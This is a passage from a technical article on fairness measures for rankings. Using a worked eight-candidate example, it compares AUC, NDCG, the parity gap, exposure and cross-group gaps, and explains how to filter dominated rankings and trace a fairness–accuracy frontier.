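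Neither measure accounts for group membership. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a ranker can have a high overall NDCG and still systematically demote one group.

### Closeness to the original ranking

Many operators have no labels, so they measure how far an adjusted ranking has moved from the model's own. Ferrara and colleagues use the Kemeny distance, which adds up a weight for every pair that the two rankings order differently:

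d = Σ w(i, j), over all pairs i, j that change order

If all pairs have equal weights that sum to 1, d is the share of pairs that change order. A bonus of 0.29 reverses 7 of the 28 pairs among the eight candidates, so d is 0.25. A second version weights each pair by the difference between its two scores, divided by the sum of these differences over all pairs. Reversing two candidates with nearly equal scores then adds very little to d, and the same bonus gives a d of 0.17.

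Other researchers compare the total score of the top k before and after re-ranking. In the admissions example from Zehlike and colleagues, swapping the fourth and fifth applicants lowered this total by 2 points out of 47. With NDCG's place weights, the total falls from 31.4 to 30.5, a smaller proportional loss, because the change is in the place with the least weight.

All these measures treat the model's scores as the truth. The original ranking therefore has a distance of zero, and any ranking that reverses two candidates with different scores has a distance above zero. Such a ranking can be fairer than the original but never as accurate, so it cannot dominate the original.

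When accuracy is measured against labels, another ranking can dominate the original. A bonus of 0.05 corrects the order of a3 and b1, which raises AUC from 0.875 to 0.9375 and puts group b ahead in one more pair. The new ranking therefore dominates the original on AUC and the parity gap.

The same change to a ranking can raise or lower NDCG, depending on which relevance values are used. The bonus of 0.29 raised NDCG when the labels were the relevance values, but it lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.944 when the model's original scores are.

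Ferrara and colleagues found that Fair Bubble Sort dominated DetConstSort and FA\*IR on all four of their data sets, with accuracy measured by the score-weighted distance. This is good evidence that their method changes the model's order less for the same fairness, but the distance does not measure whether its rankings also predict outcomes better.

### The parity gap

The simplest fairness measure asks how often each group comes out ahead. Draw one random member of each group and compare their places:

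parity gap = |Pr(a's member ranks higher) − Pr(b's member ranks higher)|

Unsupervised ranking fairness, as Cui and colleagues call it, is also known as pairwise statistical parity. It is 0 when each group ranks higher in half of the pairs with one member from each group, and 1 when every member of one group ranks above every member of the other. Computing it requires no labels.

| Bonus | Mixed pairs led by a | Mixed pairs led by b | AUC | Parity gap |
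|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 2 | 0.9375 | 0.75 |
| 0.12 | 13 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 0.16 | 11 | 5 | 0.8125 | 0.375 |
| 0.19 | 10 | 6 | 0.8125 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 7 | 0.8125 | 0.125 |
| 0.29 | 8 | 8 | 0.8125 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 6 | 10 | 0.6875 | 0.25 |

For example, the bonus in the row for 0.19 produces the order a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3, a4, b4. The next table shows which group ranks higher in each mixed pair.

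| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a | a | a | a |
| a2 | b | a | a | a |
| a3 | b | b | a | a |
| a4 | b | b | b | a |

Group a leads in ten pairs and group b in six, so the parity gap is (10 − 6)/16 = 0.25. For AUC, the successes a1, b1 and a2 hold the top three places and outrank all four failures, which makes twelve correct pairs. The last success, a4, is seventh and outranks only b4, which adds one more. The AUC is therefore 13/16 = 0.8125.

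The bonuses 0.19 and 0.32 have the same parity gap because the gap is an absolute value, but the first favours group a by ten pairs to six and the second favours group b by the same margin. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) lists thirteen properties that a group fairness measure might have, the first of which is that its value should show which group is at a disadvantage. The paper's version of the parity measure keeps its sign, as does Kallus and Zhou's cross-group gap. An analyst can compare rankings by absolute size and still record the sign, which shows where a family passes from too little adjustment to too much.

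With three or more groups, there may be no single advantaged group. Cui and colleagues point out that group 1 can have an advantage over group 2, group 2 over group 3, and group 3 over group 1. They use the largest gap between any two groups as the measure of overall disparity.

The parity gap also ignores where in the list the pairs occur. Fair Bubble Sort can produce the parity ranking b1, b2, a1, a2, a3, a4, b3, b4, in which group b holds the top two and bottom two places. If an employer interviews only the top two people, no one from group a gets an interview. Ferrara and colleagues warn that their version of the measure does not guarantee proportional representation at the top or equal exposure, and that applying it to a flawed score can give a misleading impression of fairness.

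### Gaps that depend on outcomes

Critics of the parity gap object that it ignores who did well. If more members of one group succeed, an accurate ranking will place that group higher on average. Kallus and Zhou's cross-group gap therefore uses only mixed pairs with one positive and one negative:

cross-group gap = Pr(a's positive above b's negative) − Pr(b's positive above a's negative)

Each of the two probabilities is called an xAUC. At a bonus of 0.19, group a's three successes outrank group b's three failures in seven of nine pairs, and b1 outranks a3, so the xAUCs are 7/9 and 1. The gap is 7/9 − 1, or −0.22, which favours group b.

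They also show that AUC is a weighted average of these two chances and the AUC within each group. Five of the six within-group pairs are correct at every bonus, so the AUC of every ranking in the family is

AUC = (5 + 9 × xAUC(a, b) + 1 × xAUC(b, a)) ÷ 16

The multipliers are the numbers of pairs. The cross-group gap weights the two chances equally, although one is computed from nine pairs and the other from only one, so reversing the order of b1 and a3 changes the gap from 1 to 0.

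Comparing accuracy within each group can miss this kind of disparity. Critics accused COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, of bias against Black defendants, and its maker replied that its AUC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the COMPAS data and found an AUC of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white ones, so by this test it was slightly better for Black defendants. But the two cross-group chances that their curve later brought together put Black defendants at a disadvantage. The model had a 0.604 chance of ranking a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent offence, and a 0.813 chance with the races reversed.

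A related measure is pairwise ranking fairness, from Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, who worked at Google and used it to adjust a large recommender system in commercial use. It compares each group's positives with all negatives, whichever group they belong to:

pairwise ranking gap = |Pr(a's positive above any negative) − Pr(b's positive above any negative)|

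This measure reflects how well the ranking identifies each group's successes. On the COMPAS data, the chances for the two groups were 0.698 and 0.781, a gap of 0.083. The model looks much less unfair by this measure than by the cross-group gap, because this measure also includes comparisons within each group, which were closer to equal.

### Exposure

Pairwise measures treat the gap between first and second place like the gap between ninety-first and ninety-second, but an applicant may care far more about the first. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, argue that a ranking system has responsibilities to the items it ranks as well as to its users, and they measure the attention that each group receives. Using the NDCG weights as estimates of attention:

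exposure of a group = average of 1/log₂(place + 1) over its members

exposure gap = exposure of a − exposure of b

Raising the bonus from 0.19 to 0.25 swaps places 5 and 6, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.29 swaps places 1 and 2. Each increase lowers the parity gap by 0.125, but the first changes the exposure gap by 0.015 and the second by 0.185, about twelve times as much.

The result depends on the attention weights. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the weight of a position as the share of users who examine it, which researchers can observe with eye-tracking or estimate by swapping items and recording the effect. The logarithmic weights are a convenient substitute for these measurements. Attention may depend on more than position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) describes evidence that visually prominent items draw more attention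 than their position predicts.

Singh and Joachims also offer a version that makes exposure proportional to merit, by dividing each group's exposure by its average relevance. Three of the four members of group a did well and only one member of group b did, so the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. In the unadjusted ranking, group a gets more exposure (0.63 against 0.36), but exposure divided by average relevance is 0.84 for group a and 1.44 for group b. By this version the model already favours group b, and every bonus increases the imbalance.

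### How the measure creates or removes a trade-off

The next table gives NDCG and the other gaps for the same eight rankings, with the group that each gap favours.

| Bonus | NDCG | Cross-group gap | Pairwise ranking gap | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 1.00 (a) | 0.17 (a) | 0.27 (a) |
| 0.05 | 0.983 | 0 | 0.08 (b) | 0.24 (a) |
| 0.12 | 0.971 | 0.11 (b) | 0.17 (b) | 0.22 (a) |
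| 0.16 | 0.962 | 0.22 (b) | 0.25 (b) | 0.19 (a) |
| 0.19 | 0.962 | 0.22 (b) | 0.25 (b) | 0.12 (a) |
| 0.25 | 0.962 | 0.22 (b) | 0.25 (b) | 0.11 (a) |
| 0.29 | 0.962 | 0.22 (b) | 0.25 (b) | 0.08 (b) |
| 0.32 | 0.928 | 0.44 (b) | 0.42 (b) | 0.12 (b) |

The cross-group gap involves no trade-off with accuracy, as the xOrder merge illustrated, because a bonus of 0.05 gives both the highest AUC and a gap of zero. That bonus is also the best choice under the pairwise ranking gap, although a gap of 0.08 remains. Reducing the parity gap below 0.75 requires giving up some accuracy, and a bonus of 0.29 eliminates the gap but lowers AUC by 0.125.

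In a perfect ranking, every success outranks every failure, so the cross-group gap and the pairwise ranking gap are both zero, and neither conflicts with perfect accuracy. The parity gap can be above zero even in a perfect ranking, because the groups can have different success rates. A perfect ranking of the eight candidates puts a1, a2, a4 and b1 in the top four places. Group a's three successes then outrank group b's three failures in nine pairs. Even if group b leads in the other seven, the parity gap is still 0.125, so no perfectly accurate ranking of these candidates can achieve parity.

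Whether fairness appears to reduce accuracy a lot or not at all depends partly on which fairness measure the analyst chose. The analyst cannot make that choice from the data alone. The parity gap fits the assumption that "we are all equal", and the outcome-based gaps fit the assumption that "what you see is what you get".

### When the labels are biased

AUC, NDCG and the outcome-based gaps can all be wrong if the labels are wrong more often for one group than for the other. Suppose b2 did well but a hostile manager recorded a failure. Correcting that label gives five positives and three negatives, or fifteen pairs. The unadjusted ranking orders twelve of them correctly, an AUC of 0.80, and all six rankings with bonuses from 0.05 to 0.29 order thirteen correctly, an AUC of 0.867. The measured fall in AUC from 0.9375 to 0.8125 across those bonuses came entirely from the one wrong label. With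 the label corrected, the bonus of 0.29 removes the parity gap and is as accurate as any other member of the family.

Label bias can enter a post-processed family through the data used to train the model and the data used to measure its adjusted versions. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of biased training labels by changing a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. Even a weak bias had a sizeable effect on the models' fairness, and label bias did more damage than having too few members of the group in the training data.

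Two studies tested the second route in image segmentation, where a model marks the outline of an object in a picture. Both call the problem the "biased ruler" effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted one group's labels and kept a clean set for comparison. As the corruption rose from 50% to 75% on a set of face images, the true performance gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%, but the gap measured on the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, which would have suggested that fairness was improving.

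Biased labels can also overstate a disparity. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that one disparity measure was 0.080 on accurate labels and 0.106 on biased ones. The size of this error may not carry over from segmentation to ranking, but the same kind of error can occur whenever an analyst judges a model against flawed labels.

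Missing labels, such as those of a lender's rejected applicants, cause a similar problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a policy trained to minimise the disparity among accepted people can mask the disparity in the whole population. The paper leaves out demographic parity, which means accepting the same share of each group, because the lender can compute it directly without labels. The parity gap and the exposure gap can also be computed without labels.

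If the labels understate one group's success, some or all of a measured loss of accuracy may arise because the ranking no longer reproduces that error. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites earlier studies in which researchers improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in existing data. An analyst who suspects biased labels can at least repeat the measurements under several assumptions about which labels are wrong, as with b2 above, and see whether the loss remains.

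### Scales that cannot reach their ends

Rankings often cannot reach both 0 and 1 on a measure's scale, so judging a gap by its distance from those values, as readers tend to do, can be misleading. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, Rampisela (2025) calls this problem non-realisability and finds it in all the examined measures of how evenly a recommender system spreads exposure among individual items.

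Rampisela gives the example of a measure that nominally runs from 0 to 1, with higher values fairer. A model that scores 0.2 looks unfair, but if the highest score any output could reach on that data set is 0.22, the model is close to the best possible. A measure can also make unequal results look fair. With two users, three items and three recommendations per user, a position-weighted version of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, can only take values between 0.037 and 0.156. On this index, 0 is meant to be the fairest value and 1 the least fair, so even the most unequal result possible looks relatively equal.

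The thesis identifies four causes:

- The worst score may belong only to a situation that cannot occur, such as a system that recommends nothing.
- There may be fewer places than items, so that some items must go without exposure.
- The number of places may not divide evenly among the items.
- For measures that weight places unequally or depend on extra settings, nobody may have an exact formula for the extremes.

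When the fairest and least fair achievable results are known, Rampisela rescales the measure so that they fall at opposite ends of its range.

Group measures for rankings have the same problem. With three people in each group, there are nine pairs with one person from each group. Neither group can rank ahead in exactly half of them, so the parity gap is at least 1/9. The problem shrinks in long lists, because Cui and colleagues prove that there is always a way to merge the two groups with a parity gap no greater than one divided by the size of the larger group.

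The problem can be worse at the other end of the scale, and it may persist in long lists. Ferrara and colleagues' fairness score divides the imbalance by the total number of pairs, including pairs within the same group, which can never count as unfair. In a list of 1,000 people with 100 in the protected group, placing all 100 at the bottom still gives a fairness score of 0.82.

The exposure gap is hard to interpret at both ends of its range. No order of the eight candidates brings it to zero, and the order that comes closest, at 0.014, puts one member of a group first and the other three last. The largest possible gap is 0.29, so the unadjusted model's 0.27, which looks modest on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 92% of the way from the fairest achievable value to the worst. In the version that adjusts for merit, group b receives more than its share even if all four of its members come last,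 so the gap is lowest when the two groups are completely segregated. Schumacher and colleagues also found that the minimum and maximum of the exposure measures they tested change with the length of the list, which makes scores from lists of different lengths hard to compare.

Rescaling does not change which ranking is fairer within one family measured on one set of people, because the same limits apply to every ranking and rescaling keeps the scores in the same order. The true range matters when someone sets a tolerance, such as a gap of no more than 0.1, compares two employers with different numbers of applicants, or adds accuracy and unfairness together in a single score.

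## Filtering out dominated rankings

An analyst who has an accuracy figure and a parity gap for each of the eight bonuses can discard some of them without deciding how to weigh fairness against accuracy. A careless filtering rule can fail when bonuses tie, and ties are common in small families. Here, four of the eight bonuses share an AUC of 0.8125.

### Dominance, ties and duplicates

Write A(x) for the accuracy of ranking x and U(x) for its unfairness. Then x dominates y if

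A(x) ≥ A(y) and U(x) ≤ U(y), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

Two similar relations differ from this one only in how they treat ties. Weak dominance drops the final condition, so a ranking weakly dominates a copy of itself. Strict dominance requires x to be better than y on both measures. The table shows the rankings that remain in the example after filtering by each relation, first with the original eight bonuses and then with a ninth, 0.08, which produces the same ranking as 0.05.

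| The filter discards y if another ranking... | Survivors among the eight | Survivors with 0.08 added |
|---|---|---|
| weakly dominates it | 0.05, 0.12, 0.29 | 0.12, 0.29 |
| dominates it | 0.05, 0.12, 0.29 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.29 |
| strictly dominates it | 0.05, 0.12, 0.16, 0.19, 0.25, 0.29 | the same six and 0.08 |

Under the weak relation, the rankings at 0.05 and 0.08 eliminate each other, so the family loses its most accurate ranking. A program that also compares each ranking with itself deletes them all. The strict relation removes too few rankings. It keeps the one at 0.16, which has a parity gap of 0.375, although the one at 0.29 has the same AUC and no gap.

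Papers name these dominance relations inconsistently, so anyone borrowing a definition should read the inequalities. *A practical guide to optimizing industrial thermal spraying through comparative multi-objective optimization* calls the relation in the middle row "weak dominance", while *Enabling target-aware molecule generation to follow multi objectives with Pareto MCTS* calls the same relation strict. Roughgarden (2014), in *Instance-Optimal Geometric Algorithms*, defines dominance as being bigger in both coordinates. That is harmless there because the lecture assumes that no two values are equal, but code that applied this definition to a family like this one would keep six rankings when only three belong.

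A tutorial for the open-source Python toolkit Fairlearn, *GridSearch with Census Data*, has the same weakness. It trains 31 models to predict income and filters them on error and disparity, keeping a model if its error is no higher than the lowest error among all models with equal or smaller disparity. This correctly removes a model that ties another on disparity and makes more errors, but it keeps one that ties on error and has more disparity. Applied to the eight bonuses, with 1 − AUC as the error, the code keeps the same six as the strict relation. Exact ties in error are probably rare among 31 models measured on tens of thousands of people, so the tutorial's results may be unaffected. The difference is large when only a few dozen candidates are being ranked.

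### Sorting once and sweeping once

The obvious method compares every ranking with every other. A faster one needs a single sort:

1. Sort the rankings from most to least accurate. Where two are equally accurate, put the fairer one first.
2. Go down the list, remembering the smallest gap so far.
3. Keep a ranking if its gap is smaller than that, and discard it otherwise.

| Bonus | AUC | Parity gap | Smallest gap before it | Result |
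|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9375 | 0.75 | none | keep |
| 0.12 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.75 | keep |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.625 | discard |
| 0.29 | 0.8125 | 0 | 0.625 | keep |
| 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0.125 | 0 | discard |
| 0.19 | 0.8125 | 0.25 | 0 | discard |
| 0.16 | 0.8125 | 0.375 | 0 | discard |
| 0.32 | 0.6875 | 0.25 | 0 | discard |

The rankings with bonuses of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.29 are not dominated. Those at 0.05 and 0.12 dominate the unadjusted model, 0.29 dominates 0.16, 0.19 and 0.25, and 0.19, 0.25 and 0.29 each dominate 0.32. The sweep could have stopped at 0.29, since no later ranking can have a gap below zero.

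The method works because any ranking that dominates another comes before it in the sorted list. The dominating ranking is either more accurate, or equally accurate and fairer, in which case the tie-break puts it first. So when the sweep reaches a ranking with a smaller gap than every ranking above it, no other ranking dominates it. If its gap is not smaller, the ranking above it with the smallest gap is at least as accurate and at least as fair, and dominates it unless the two are equal on both measures. *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2005) uses the fact that dominating items come first in a sorted list to design filters for large databases.

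When rankings have the same AUC and the same gap, the sweep as written keeps the first and drops the rest. This is right for 0.05 and 0.08 because they are the same ranking. But two different rankings can tie on both measures while placing different people at the top, and an analyst may want to see both. Adding "or if it equals the last ranking kept on both measures" to step 3 keeps them both.

The tie-break in step 1 is easy to forget, but without it the four rankings with an AUC of 0.8125 might come in order of bonus size. Each would then improve on the one before, so 0.16, 0.19 and 0.25 would all wrongly survive. Rounding can cause the same error when a computer stores two equal AUCs as numbers that differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Storing the number of correctly ordered pairs instead, which is 13 for all four rankings, avoids this.

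Sorting n rankings takes steps proportional to n log n, and the sweep adds only n more. Comparing all pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight rankings and 1,225 for fifty. The difference is negligible at these sizes, but for a million rankings, comparing all pairs takes about 500 billion comparisons, while sorting takes about 20 million. Roughgarden notes that n log n is the best possible bound that depends on n alone, but that an algorithm by Kirkpatrick and Seidel does better when few rankings are undominated. It splits the family at the median accuracy, finds the fairest ranking in the more accurate half, keeps it, deletes everything it dominates, and repeats the process on what remains of each half. If h rankings are undominated, the number of steps is proportional to n log h.

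### Equal fairness is not equal merit

An employer that accepts the first ranking to meet its fairness target may miss a more accurate one that is just as fair. In the nine-item list from Cui and colleagues, two orderings have no fairness gap, but one has an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance, and the other 0.83. The gap alone gives no reason to prefer either. A dominance filter discards the first because the second has the same gap and a higher AUC.

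The gap allows this because the two probabilities it compares can be equal when both are poor. If both are one half, the gap is zero, but the cross-group order is no better than random. Cui and colleagues make a related criticism of Kallus and Zhou's curve, that the search for α does not explicitly consider accuracy.

### Pooling several methods

The filter can compare rankings from different kinds of adjustment. An analyst can put the rankings produced by bonuses, curves, merges and minimum shares into one list, provided that all of them are evaluated on the same people and labels, with the same measures.

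In the running example, the curve at α = 7 has an AUC of 0.75 and a parity gap of 0.125. The Fair Bubble Sort list that begins with b1 and b2 has an AUC of 0.75 and no gap, and DetConstSort's alternating list is the same as the ranking for a bonus of 0.19. The ranking for a bonus of 0.29 dominates all three. The curve at α = 5 produces the same ranking as a bonus of 0.12, so the filter keeps it as a duplicate. None of these lists changes the frontier, though a good ranking from another method could have removed some of the bonus rankings.

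The pool can also include retrained models. Peng and Menzies (2025) trained candidates with different configuration settings and plotted each by its F1 score, a measure of classification performance, and its disparate impact score, a measure of fairness. More than one candidate was non-dominated. Higher is better for both of these scores, but lower is better for a parity gap, so the direction of each comparison has to match the measure.

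Pooling rankings from several methods gives a fairer comparison than using one setting of each. Cui and colleagues tested xOrder against a penalty added during training, a constrained training method and Kallus and Zhou's curve. They varied the trade-off parameter for the first three, which gave a line of points for each, while the curve gave a single point. They averaged every setting over ten runs. With a linear model, xOrder outperformed the others. On a set of intensive-care records, neither the training penalty nor the curve reached a low parity gap, so a pooled filter would have had only xOrder's points to keep at low gaps. In a larger pool, though, more rankings can pass the filter by luck.

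Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, suggest another way to compare two models. They build a frontier for each, drop the points below a minimum AUC, and prefer the model with the remaining point closest to zero unfairness, measured by Euclidean distance over three fairness measures. This reduces each frontier to one number, but it treats a unit of each measure as equally important. Pooling the two frontiers and checking which model's points remain undominated avoids this assumption, though it may not show which model is better.

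### Ignoring trivial differences

Dominance counts every difference, however small. A ranking with an AUC of 0.8401 and a gap of 0.18 is not dominated by one with an AUC of 0.8400 and a gap of 0.12, although hardly anyone would accept the larger gap for an extra 0.0001 of AUC. The frontier of a large family can contain many such points. The remedy is to set a tolerance, a difference in accuracy too small to matter.

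The simple version discards a ranking if some fairer one is less accurate by no more than the tolerance. A chain of these eliminations can lose more accuracy than the tolerance allows. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0625, or one correctly ordered pair out of the sixteen. The ranking with a bonus of 0.29 is fairer than the one with 0.12 and exactly 0.0625 less accurate, so it eliminates 0.12. In the same way, 0.12 eliminates 0.05. Only 0.29 remains, and its AUC is 0.125 below that of 0.05, twice the tolerance.

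The analyst can avoid this problem by comparing rankings only with those already kept. After filtering by ordinary dominance, the analyst starts from the fairest remaining ranking and works towards the most accurate, keeping a ranking only if its accuracy exceeds that of the last one kept by more than the tolerance. In this example, the analyst keeps 0.29, skips 0.12 and keeps 0.05. For every ranking skipped, the final set contains a fairer one that is less accurate by at most the tolerance.

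The right tolerance depends on both the measure and the user. Fairlearn notes that the disparities in its plot cover a wider range than the accuracies, so a difference of 0.01 is a smaller share of the disparity range than of the accuracy range. The tolerance is also a judgement about what matters, and it should appear next to the frontier. Otherwise, a reader who sees two points where the data gave three would not know why.

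### Three or more criteria

Fairlearn's tutorial warns that an analyst might not want to filter at all, because other considerations may matter besides error and the disparity for one attribute. One response is to add those considerations to the filter. Suppose an employer also wants to change the model's order as little as possible, measured by the number of pairs each bonus reverses. The counts are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, from the smallest of the eight bonuses to the largest. The 0.29 bonus no longer dominates 0.16, because it reverses seven pairs instead of four. The filter removes only 0.32 and keeps the other seven rankings, including the unadjusted one.

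A new criterion can let more rankings survive when it conflicts with the old ones. If the employer adds the cross-group gap instead, the survivors are still 0.05, 0.12 and 0.29, and adding the exposure gap as well changes nothing. Extra criteria never remove an earlier survivor, except where two rankings tied on every earlier measure and the new one separates them.

Godfrey and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of surviving rankings when the criteria are statistically independent and values rarely repeat. For two criteria, it follows from the sweep. The i-th ranking in the sorted list survives if it is the fairest of the first i, which has probability 1/i, so the expected number of survivors is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Each further criterion repeats the sum, replacing the numerator of each 1/i with the previous total for the first i rankings. For fifty rankings, this gives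 about 4.5 survivors with two criteria, 11 with three and 19 with four. Repeated values lower these numbers. Accuracy and fairness are not independent, and more rankings survive than the formula predicts where they conflict. Fewer survive where two fairness measures largely agree.

The sweep also has to change when there are more than two criteria. With two, the program only needs to remember the smallest gap so far, but with more, it has to compare each new ranking with every ranking it has kept. Sorting still helps, because no later ranking can dominate one that has been kept. But if nearly all the rankings are kept, the program does almost as much work as comparing every pair.

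Hsu and colleagues filtered on AUC and on how far each result violated three fairness conditions. Their method sorts a classifier's scores into bins and moves some people between bins, with a limit on each violation. Demographic parity requires the groups to have the same distribution of scores. Equalised odds requires the same among the positives and among the negatives, and predictive rate parity requires a given score to imply the same success rate in each group. The researchers tried seven limits for each condition, 343 combinations in all, and kept the non-dominated results. The table shows a starting point and two moves from it to other points on the frontier.

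| Move | AUC | Demographic parity violation | Equalised odds violation | Predictive rate parity violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7434 | 0.0123 | 0.0180 | 0.0123 |
| Give up AUC for predictive rate parity | 0.7422 | 0.0123 | 0.0180 | 0.0067 |
| Give up demographic parity for predictive rate parity | 0.7436 | 0.0152 | 0.0123 | 0.0067 |

The first move nearly halves one violation and lowers AUC by 0.0012. The second slightly worsens demographic parity but improves every other measure, including accuracy, so the conflict there is between definitions of fairness. Hsu and colleagues also looked for points with lower AUC that improved demographic parity or equalised odds without worsening the other violations, and found none.

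Filtering removes a ranking only if another in the pool dominates it, so the frontier depends on how good the solver's solutions are. Hsu and colleagues had 343 problems to solve, so they built their frontier with a fast solver that may stop at a local optimum, instead of a slower one that can prove a solution optimal. This probably matters little for the insurance data they used to plot the frontier, since the two solvers' average AUCs in a separate test were 0.7411 and 0.7413. On the COMPAS data, however, the fast solver reached only 0.514, against 0.738 for the slow one, and a frontier built from its output could consist largely of poor solutions that nothing in the pool dominates.

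## The shape of the frontier and what lies between its points

The dominance filter leaves three of the eight rankings, those with bonuses of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.29. A family contains a finite number of rankings, so its frontier is always a set of separate points, although charts usually join them with a line. Balances between the points are available only if the operator can mix several rankings.

### Dots, staircases and straight lines

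For an operator who must use one fixed ranking, the frontier should be drawn as a staircase. Suppose an employer caps the parity gap and uses the most accurate ranking within the cap. With a cap of 0.75 or more, the best AUC is 0.9375. With a cap from 0.625 up to 0.75, it is 0.875, and with any cap below 0.625 it is 0.8125. Tightening the cap from 0.6 to 0.1 doesn't change the ranking, because the employer was already using the one with no gap. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) formally defines such a surface as the boundary of the region that the points dominate.

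A straight line between two points on the frontier is valid if the operator can mix the two rankings, for example by showing one to some users and the other to the rest. Otherwise, the line includes trade-offs that the operator cannot achieve. The same problem arises in designing structures to be stiff and use little material. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) shows that the frontier there consists of pieces of several curves, one for each layout of holes, with no guarantee that good designs exist between the pieces. The frontier of a pooled family can have similar gaps. If one point comes from a group bonus and its neighbour from a minimum-share rule, no setting lies between the two methods.

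### Slopes as prices

The slope between two frontier points is a price, the accuracy given up divided by the disparity removed.

| Move | AUC given up | Parity gap removed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 to 0.29 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 to 0.29 directly | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

At an exchange rate of 0.10 AUC per unit of gap, reducing the gap by 0.1 lowers AUC by 0.01. Each of the two small moves puts one more positive–negative pair in the wrong order, but the move from 0.05 to 0.12 turns one mixed pair in group b's favour, while the move from 0.12 to 0.29 turns five. So 0.12 is a poor place to stop, because the employer would miss the more efficient of the two moves.

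The accuracy lost per unit of fairness gained between two neighboring points applies only to the whole move. An employer at 0.12 cannot get half of the next step's fairness gain for half the accuracy loss unless it can mix rankings. The rate also depends on the units. Hsu and colleagues gave up 0.0012 of AUC to reduce their predictive rate parity violation by 0.0056, a rate of about 0.21. Because a unit of that violation is not a unit of the parity gap, their figure can't be used to judge whether a rate of 0.10 is low.

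### The rankings that a weighted sum misses

Many methods search for good rankings by combining the two measures into one score:

score = AUC − λ × parity gap

The weight λ is the most AUC the analyst will give up to reduce the gap by one unit. The xOrder objective has this form, with a different gap, and so do most penalties that developers add to a training loss. A simple approach is to try many values of λ and keep the highest-scoring ranking for each. The next table shows the scores of the three frontier rankings.

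| λ | Bonus 0.05 | Bonus 0.12 | Bonus 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.938** | 0.875 | 0.813 |
| 0.1 | **0.863** | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| 1/6 | **0.813** | 0.771 | **0.813** |
| 0.3 | 0.713 | 0.688 | **0.813** |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.563 | **0.813** |

The ranking at 0.05 has the highest score when λ is below 1/6, the trade-off rate for moving directly from 0.05 to 0.29, and the ranking at 0.29 has the highest score when λ is above 1/6. The ranking at 0.12 never has the highest score, because it scores above 0.05 only if λ is greater than 0.5 and above 0.29 only if λ is less than 0.1. Trying more values of λ therefore will not select it.

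On the plane, all points with the same weighted-sum score lie on a straight line. Raising the score slides the line towards the best corner, and the highest-scoring ranking is the last point it touches. The 0.12 ranking lies behind the line that joins its two neighbours, so one of them scores higher whatever the weights. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for multi-objective problems, calls points that some weighted sum can find "supported" and the others "unsupported".

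According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), if the attainable points, together with everything worse than them, form a convex region, then a weighted sum of the objectives can find every frontier point for some choice of weights. If the frontier instead curves inwards along its whole length, weighted sums find only its two end points, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024).

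*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure with two kinds of unfairness, one in how a policy treats people and one in the outcomes that follow. Its three example policies have unfairness scores of (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5). None dominates another, yet no weighted sum of the two scores selects the middle policy. The 0.5 looks like an error, since the paper's formula for the data gives 0.9, but the three points as printed still illustrate the problem.

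Their remedy is the weighted Tchebycheff method. The analyst notes the best value of each measure, here an AUC of 0.9375 and a gap of 0, and calculates how far each ranking falls short on each. The method selects the ranking whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. If AUC counts ten times as much as the gap, the larger weighted shortfall is 0.75 for the bonus of 0.05, 0.625 for 0.12 and 1.25 for 0.29, so the method selects 0.12. Any multiple between 5 and 12 gives the same result, while lower multiples select 0.29 and higher ones select 0.05, so varying the multiple finds all three.

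Comparing rankings by their larger shortfall requires a tie-break. At a multiple of 4, the dominated rankings at 0.16, 0.19 and 0.25 have the same larger shortfall as the one at 0.29, because all four have the same AUC. Bian and colleagues break such ties with a second comparison.

A solver that returns one ranking for each λ leaves out unsupported rankings, even if it is exact. This doesn't affect an analyst who has already measured every member of a family, because the dominance filter compares the points directly.

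### Tossing a coin between two rankings

Suppose the employer tosses a fair coin and uses the 0.05 ranking for heads and the 0.29 ranking for tails. The expected AUC is (0.9375 + 0.8125)/2 = 0.875, and the expected parity gap is (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375. The ranking at 0.12 has the same AUC but a larger gap, 0.625, so the coin toss beats it.

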